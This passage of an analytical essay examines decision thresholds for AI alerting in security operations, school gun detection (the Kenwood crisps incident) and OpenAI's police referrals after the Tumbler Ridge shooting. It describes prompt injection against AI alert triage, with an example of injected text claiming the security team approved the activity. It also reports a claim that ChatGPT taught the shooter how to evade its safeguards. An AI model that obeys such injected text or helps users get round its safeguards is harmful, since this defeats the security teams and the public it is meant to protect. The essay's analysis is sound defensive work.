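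The 225 alerts also came from one attack, so they are far from 225 independent cases. The 16 versions of each emergency in the ChatGPT Health test had the same limitation. Missing 40% of alerts doesn't mean missing 40% of attacks, because one scan of the web server caused 126 alerts, and an analyst who saw any of them might have uncovered the rest. Only two alerts came from the stage where the intruder gained greater control of a machine, which is too few to show how well the AI recognises that stage. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do much better.

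### Investigation and containment need different thresholds

Nobody seems to have published an independent figure for how often an AI verdict shuts down a computer or account by mistake. Tsegai and colleagues let the AI escalate an alert but not act on it. Their redesigned system escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, a company with 20,000 harmless alerts a day would order more than 200 unnecessary isolations a day if every escalation triggered automatic isolation.

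Analysts could probably cope with 200 extra alerts, but few companies could cope with 200 extra shutdowns. The second premise therefore holds for investigation but not for containment, and a company needs a low threshold for investigating and a much higher one for containing. It can set the containment threshold lower for a laptop that one employee uses than for a server that everyone needs.

Security categories are also only partially ordered. Alerts have priority levels, but a company may choose the playbook by type of attack, such as phishing or ransomware. Confusing phishing with ransomware is neither under-triage nor over-triage. A loss matrix still works because it requires only a harm for each pair of categories, not an order.

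The premise about deception does not hold at all for security alerts, because an intruder wants the AI to dismiss them. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) lists prompt injection as a risk for AI systems that triage alerts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read, such as a file name or a web request. The attacker might add a sentence saying that the security team has already approved the activity.

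Deception weakens any guarantee based on past cases. The system in *REFINE* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, must catch every high-risk alert in the set used to improve it, and only then tries to close more of the harmless ones. Those priorities are right, but after catching all of 300 past attacks, the system could still have a miss rate of about 1%, even if attackers don't try to deceive it. If an intruder has found a trick that works, the miss rate for their next attack could be close to 100%.

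Dismissed attacks are also hard to count. A closed alert may get no further review, and a careful intruder can stay hidden for months. Security teams have no equivalent of the hospital records that show which callers classified as "minor" were seriously ill. Unlike ambulance services, however, they can test the AI by attacking their own network and seeing which alerts it dismisses. They should vary the attacks between tests and have analysts run fresh searches on a random sample of closed alerts.

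### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, software that searches the school system's camera images for guns, flagged him. Allen told The Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and found only an empty packet. The students' lawsuit alleges that eight officers came and handcuffed all four boys (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

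By then, officials had cancelled the alert. The timeline comes from the *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which Baltimore County Public Schools issued jointly with the police.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Three officials reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
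| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived |

Two of the three officials worked for the school system, one as its executive director of school safety and the other as a safety manager. The third was the police department's liaison for schools. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring staff had also looked at the images before sending them on. According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. Human review therefore failed once and then worked, all within two minutes.

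The cancellation didn't stop the response because the response went through Kenwood's principal, not the school system's safety department. The system sends alerts to principals "for awareness purposes", and only the safety department is supposed to call the police. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general warned that doing this on a phone can cause a user to overlook the cancellation message, The Banner reported. The principal tried to contact safety staff and learned of the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

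The alert also changed as people passed it on. It began as an image for review, but the first officer arrived in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", which left out the software's uncertainty and the officials' decision. According to the lawsuit, the responding officers hadn't seen the cancellation, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that the precinct checked the alert's status in the six minutes before the officers arrived.

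The school system and Omnilert said the technology had worked as intended, which is a fair description of software meant to show possible guns to a person. But the whole system also included the design of the text message and its list of recipients. Fifteen people got the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. If each had an independent 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one would do so would be 14%.

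The principal in effect chose the more urgent response, as ambulance dispatchers are always allowed to do. A person who believes a student has a gun, and can't reach the safety office, has good reason to call the police. But when the more urgent response involves drawn guns, nobody should be able to restart it without first seeing that it was cancelled. A cancelled alert should have "cancelled" written across its image, and police dispatchers should check the alert's current status before sending officers and again while the officers are on their way.

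The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages and training staff twice a year. He also found no bias, reasoning that the software looks for objects and doesn't consider race. But a detector can make more mistakes with darker skin or certain clothing even if nobody told it to consider race, so the school system would have to compare false alerts across groups of students to rule bias out. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which can't be determined by testing the software.

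### Why most gun alerts are false

Guns are so rare in camera images that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a school district's cameras record 10 million sightings of people in a year, and a gun is visible in 10 of them. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other sightings (a specificity of 99.99%) would produce about 1,000 false alerts.

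| System | Real guns flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9 | 1,000 | 99.1% |
| Detector that catches all 10 guns | 10 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Detector with a tenth as many false alerts | 9 | 100 | 91.7% |
| Original detector, then a human reviewer | 8.1 | 10 | 55% |

The reviewer in the last row rejects 99% of the false alerts and mistakenly rejects 10% of the real ones. Reviewing images improves the alerts far more than perfect sensitivity would, and it takes a minute or two for each.

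Baltimore County's figures show a similar pattern. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 1 flag in 2,500 led to such a call. The lawsuit calls more than 99% of the alerts false positives. That probably overstates the software's errors, because some alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. Even a good detector would have roughly this rate of false positives when guns are this rare, so the rate alone is weak evidence of the software's quality.

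Under the medical formula for a decision threshold, sending armed police to every alert from the original detector is the better choice only if missing a gun is more than about 111 times as bad as an armed response to an innocent student (1,000 false alerts divided by 9 real ones). After the review, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Some people would accept even the first ratio, given how many children a shooting can kill, but that would mean 1,000 armed responses to false alerts a year, each with a small chance that an officer shoots someone. According to the complaint, one officer told the Kenwood students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem".

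Quick correction at the scene does much less good for weapon alerts than in medicine. An unnecessary ambulance crew can leave, but an armed officer has to approach the student to correct a false alarm, and that encounter is the main harm. The checking therefore has to happen earlier. Schools can also use milder responses during the review, such as keeping students indoors. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that a few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police responded to another alert at Parkville High School, where they moved students and searched the building without finding a weapon.

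Detectors also miss guns. In May 2026, a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the gunman's weapon before the shooting began. The claim is unproven. Cameras can't see a gun under a coat, where someone planning an attack has reason to hide it. A school will rarely learn about a missed gun that nobody fired, so it can't work out the detector's sensitivity from daily use. Staff could test it by carrying replicas past the cameras while the building is empty, provided that the police know about the test.

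The four Kenwood students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

### When an AI company should call the police

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account. Its automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers had then considered whether to tell the police. They decided not to because the information they had at the time showed no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold, according to a letter from an OpenAI vice president to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026).

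OpenAI's published threshold for referring users to police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to 1130 NewsRadio. The company gave two reasons for not setting it lower. O'Leary's letter cites the privacy of the many people who use ChatGPT responsibly. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, reports that OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

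Critics reply that the company had enough information to act. The Decoder reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police before management decided against it, and Edelson emphasises that some of them wanted to. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities. The province also says OpenAI didn't mention the account when it met provincial officials the day after the shooting. OpenAI did contact the federal police about the shooter after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

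Both sides may be partly right, because the threshold combines how likely an attack is with how soon it might come. Eight months before the attack, the reviewers may have been correct that nothing was imminent. But they could only choose between a referral and a ban, with no response in between for someone who might become dangerous later. Medical triage has categories for patients who should see a doctor within days or weeks. An AI company could similarly ask threat assessment specialists to review such an account again after a month.

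Because the threshold has two parts, messages also can't be ranked in a single order of urgency. A vague plan for tonight and a detailed plan for next year are both serious but need different responses. Threats to others also need a different response from the suicidal messages for which ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-line notice inconsistently.

Banning the shooter's account also made it harder for OpenAI to see the case again, because the shooter used a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. An ambulance service that stopped answering a worrying caller would similarly lose track of the patient. The shooter may also have deceived the system in other ways. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that a journalist who obtained some of the chats says ChatGPT taught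 the shooter how to get round its safeguards.

Local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, Israel National News reported. This weakens the claim that a referral would have prevented the attack, since the earlier visits hadn't. But it also supports a referral, because each would have judged the risk better if the police had known about the violent chats and OpenAI had known about the guns.

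OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to the police. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account today. That shows the new rule would have caught one known case, but it doesn't show how many harmless users are also referred. People write violent fiction, make bad jokes and describe fantasies they will never act on. As with guns on camera, real attackers are so rare among them that most referrals could be false alarms even with good reviewers.

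OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for judging the number, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that it gave no breakdown. Seattle made a similar mistake when it treated a rise in nurse-line transfers as success. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. To be useful, the reports would have to include how many accounts reviewers considered, how many they referred and what the police found.

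Even those figures would leave the true error rate uncertain. If officers visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. If OpenAI doesn't refer someone, it usually learns whether that person was dangerous only if they attack. Reviewers therefore get vivid evidence of their worst misses but almost none about the harmless people they were right to leave alone. Reviewing a random sample of past cases without knowing the outcomes would help them judge the threshold more fairly.

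British Columbia's lawsuit could move the reporting threshold further. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet ruled that an AI company has a duty to warn the police. If a court did, OpenAI would pay for the attacks it failed to report, while its users would bear most of the harm from mistaken referrals. This would give the company a financial reason to report too many people, so a legal duty to warn should come with a duty to measure false alarms.
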